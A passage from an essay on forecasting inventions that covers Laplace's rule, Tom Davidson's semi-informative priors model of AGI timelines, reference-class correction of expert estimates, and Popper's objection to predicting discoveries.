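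Anyone who follows the rule must also keep moving her forecast, because her median wait always equals the time since the search began. Each year of failure therefore moves her median date two years later. I. J. Good's forecast was 16 years ahead in 1962 and 24 years ahead in 1970, which fits the rule exactly if the search began in 1946. This is probably a coincidence, since his 1959 guess of 20 years does not fit.

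### When effort grows

A constant yearly rate means that a year of work on translation was as likely to succeed in 1950 as in 2005. But in 1950 a few people were exchanging ideas on paper, and by 2005 large companies were working on the problem with computers many thousands of times faster. Another contributor to the discussion of Laplace's rule made the same objection to assuming a constant rate for AI, because better technology presumably makes success more likely each year.

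One remedy is to count effort instead of years, which turns the formula into

future effort ÷ (past effort + future effort).

If the total effort to date doubles every five years, the next five years will add as much work as all the previous years combined. The chance of success in that time is then 50 percent, whether the field is ten years old or sixty.

The correction can also go the other way. Suppose, using invented figures, that translation research ran at full strength from 1949 to 1966 and at one-fifth strength for the next twenty years. By 1986 the field would have done 21 years' worth of full-strength work instead of 37. The chance of success in the next five years would then be 1/22, or about 5 percent, at one-fifth strength and 5/26, or about 19 percent, at full strength. The calendar formula gives 12 percent in both cases.

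Counting effort can still mislead if success depends on something else. If good translation needed more digital text than existed before 1990, no amount of work on dictionaries could have produced it. The failures up to then would be strong evidence against dictionary-based methods but almost no evidence about methods that rely on large amounts of text.

### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to deal with these problems in a model of AI progress, described in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded AI as a field. Each year she learns how many researchers there are, how much computing power they use, and that nobody has built AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He asked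 what probability she should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

Laplace's rule, with 64 years of failure up to 2020, gives 20 percent. But the same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance in their first ten. Even Simon was not that optimistic. Davidson therefore replaced the 50 percent with a lower figure, 1/*N*, which represents how hard the problem looked before anyone started. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success within the next *m* years after *n* years of failure is

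*m* ÷ (*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*).

This is the formula *t* ÷ (*T* + *t*) with *N* − 1 imaginary years of failure added before the real ones. Davidson's preferred first-year chance for AGI was 1/300, as though researchers had already failed for 299 years by 1956. That gives a 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2 percent, chance of AGI in the sixteen years to 2036. Without the 64 real years of failure, the chance would be 16 ÷ 315, or 5.1 percent, so those years lowered the estimate by less than one percentage point.

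The same adjustment makes the translation figures more sensible. Suppose someone in 1949 had given translation a 1 in 30 chance of success in the first year, which in this model means an even chance within 29 years.

| January of | Years of failure | Chance within five years, flat prior | Chance within five years, starting from 1/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 5 | 50% | 13% |
| 1966 | 17 | 23% | 10% |
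| 2006 | 57 | 8% | 5% |

Her estimate for 1966 is the 10 percent used in the example about promises. If informative experts had then promised success, she should have raised it to 18 percent. Translation's disappointing record is not a reason to lower the 10 percent further, because she already counted the 17 years of failure when she arrived at it.

The first-year chance matters most in the model. Davidson based it on several reference classes and admitted that all the arguments were fairly weak. His most relevant class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successful examples, which took a median of 75 years, and tried to allow for having picked only successes. He assumed that only two technologies in history had transformed work and society. The best data came from notable mathematical conjectures, about 1 in 170 of which are solved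 in a given year, but he thought these were the least like AGI. The last column of the table applies the formula to each figure.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies, lowest defensible figure | 1/3000 | 0.5% |
| Ambitious technologies, conservative | 1/300 | 4% |
| Ambitious technologies, optimistic | 1/50 | 12% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
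| Mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |

The highest estimate is 24 times the lowest, and both come from the same reference class. Even after choosing a class, Davidson had to decide how typical AGI was of that class.

To allow for growth, he also counted trials in units other than years. In one version, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total work AI researchers have ever done. He used percentages because progress in most fields takes more and more research, so a thousand extra hours should count for less in a large field than in a new one. A field growing at a steady rate then has the same number of trials every year, with more trials if the rate is higher. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year, compared with about 4 percent for American research effort overall, so this version raised his central estimate from 4 to 8 percent.

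Another version counts each 1 percent increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system as one trial, and gives a probability of about 15 percent. This figure is higher partly because it allows for the possibility that the search only really began around 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, in which case earlier failures would be weak evidence.

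Davidson combined the three versions, allowed a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated the probability of AGI at about 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Under other assumptions he found plausible, his estimates for 2036 ranged from 1 to 18 percent. If nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell to 4.6 percent.

His most useful conclusion for judging old promises is that failure mainly discredits people who expected quick success. Someone in 1956 might have thought there was a 20 percent chance that AGI was impossible. If she also thought that AGI, if possible, had a 1 in 300 chance of arriving in the first year, 64 years of failure should have raised her 20 percent only to 23. If she had given it a 1 in 10 chance, they should have raised it to 67 percent. So someone who now thinks the chance of AGI by 2036 is well below 5 percent can't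 justify this mainly by the long record of failure. Within the model, she must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Responses to the model

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser and the computer scientist Joe Halpern reviewed Davidson's report. Their criticisms included that its figures were too precise and that someone so uncertain should use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Davidson partly agreed about precision, writing that only the first significant figure was meaningful.

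A reader who commented on a summary of the model objected more basically that a "first trial" at building AGI had no clear meaning, so a probability for it was useless. It is hard to imagine what a 1 in 300 chance of AGI in 1956 would have looked like, since nobody then had a computer remotely powerful enough. Davidson would reply that the figure only sets the general shape of the forecast. He also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, which makes success in the early years almost impossible. When such a model and the original gave the same chance of success in the first century, their probabilities after fifty years agreed to within a factor of about two. This holds only if nobody knows how many steps remain.

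A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, an online introduction to the work, pointed out that the method should also apply to mind reading and to treatments that extend life faster than people age. Davidson had considered that if he gave every ambitious project a generous chance, he would predict far more breakthroughs per decade than anyone has seen. This was one of his reasons for keeping the first-year chance below about 1 in 100.

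Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) lists what Davidson's model leaves out, above all any evidence of how close researchers are to AGI. Davidson omitted this evidence on purpose, to provide a starting point to which people could add it. By 2026 there is much to add, including ten years of test results. One of his inputs also looks dated. His central estimate assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $1 billion of computing, but a forecast in Planned Obsolescence had a run passing that figure by 2025. If one did, much of the growth he expected by 2036 happened in the first five years, without producing AGI by his definition. The chance of AGI now depends on how much more growth follows.

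The model was also only one of several that Open Philanthropy published. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a later online discussion, recalled that the model implied much later dates than a report based on comparisons with the brain, which gave a median about 30 years away. A third report implied much earlier dates.

### Correcting a date by past delays

Laplace's rule and Davidson's model ignore the date an expert gives. In the late 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a procedure that starts from that date and adjusts it using the delays in similar cases. The idea came partly from Kahneman's experience on a team in Israel that was writing a school course on decision making. The members guessed that they would finish in one and a half to two and a half years, but they took eight. After the members guessed, Kahneman asked the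 team's curriculum expert how long similar groups had taken. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, though he had not thought of those groups when he made his own optimistic guess.

In Kahneman and Tversky's procedure, the forecaster finds the average for a reference class, then moves from it towards the expert's estimate only as far as such estimates have proved informative. In its simplest form,

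corrected wait = class average + *k* × (expert's estimate − class average),

where *k* runs from 0, if experts' estimates have had no relation to the outcomes, to 1, if they deserve full trust. Suppose similar projects took 20 years on average and an expert promises this one in five. If *k* is 0.2, the corrected wait is 20 + 0.2 × (5 − 20) = 17 years. If *k* is 0, it is simply 20 years, and the expert might as well have said nothing. The later date then comes entirely from the reference class, and the broken promises only justify ignoring the new one.

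Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a working method. He and his colleagues collected the planned and actual costs of hundreds of roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. In 2004 he helped the British transport department set standard corrections to cost estimates. Railway planners had to add 40 percent to their estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 percent for an 80 percent chance. The method suits railways because engineers have finished many of them, and a new one is similar to earlier ones.

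Forecasts of inventions are harder to correct this way, because each invention happens only once and people disagree about which others it resembles. The table shows how long a new promise of "five years" would take to fulfill if it were delayed in the same proportion as one earlier case.

| Earlier forecast | Realised ÷ promised interval | A new "five years" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Coulom on Go, 2014 | 0.2 | 1 year |
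| Brin on driverless rides, 2012 | 1.6 | 8 years |
| Dostert on translation, 1954, if rough technical output counts | 2 to 3 | 10 to 15 years |
| Bhabha on fusion power, 1955, in Time's version | More than 3.5 | More than 17 years |
| Simon on chess, 1957 | 4 | 20 years |
| Dostert on translation, 1954, if free public translation is required | 10 to 17 | 50 to 85 years |

The corrected wait ranges from one year to 85, and Dostert's forecast alone produces two very different answers. An AI company that chose Go as its precedent and a critic who chose translation would both be taking the outside view.

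Combining the cases does not solve the problem, because famous cases are not a fair sample. It also requires deciding whether Coulom belongs with the others. He was a specialist answering a journalist's question, with no product to sell, so he fits the class "expert forecasts about computers" but not "promises by people seeking money". Without him, every case in the table ran late.

A forecaster can make the choice of reference class less arbitrary by defining it before she looks up the delays. She might include every forecast that a project's leader made to its funders, for example, or every forecast that extended a measured trend. She should include unfinished projects too. She can still find the median delay without knowing when they will end, as long as they make up fewer than half of the class and have all already run past that median. If two sensible classes give very different answers,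 she can give each some weight, as Davidson did, and accept a wide range.

### Popper's objection

All these methods assume that people can say something useful about discoveries nobody has made yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it. Since the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, he concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either.

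The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the argument with a Stone Age man who predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is. As soon as the man describes the rim, the spokes and the axle, he has invented the wheel himself, so he can no longer predict its invention.

The argument works well against forecasts of how people will solve a problem. Nobody in 1954 could have described the neural networks that now translate most ordinary prose without inventing them. But a forecaster often needs to know only that someone will solve the problem. Dostert could say what translation was, and check whether a machine had done it, without knowing how such a machine would work. He also had good reason to think the problem could be solved, because human translators solve it every day. The people who forecast the 2025 benchmark scores also did not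 need to know how AI companies would change their models.

This reply contradicts Popper less than it may seem to, because he accepted that some predictions about society remain possible. The reply also has limits. Nobody can forecast the solution to a problem that nobody has thought of, which is one reason old lists of predictions omit so many important inventions. And when success depends on a missing idea, its date is harder to forecast than whether it will eventually happen, because the forecaster can't tell how much work it will take to find an idea she can't describe.

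The same difficulty faces people who say "never" without a proof, as Bar-Hillel did about the box in the pen. To know that no future method will work, they would have to know something about every method people have yet to invent.
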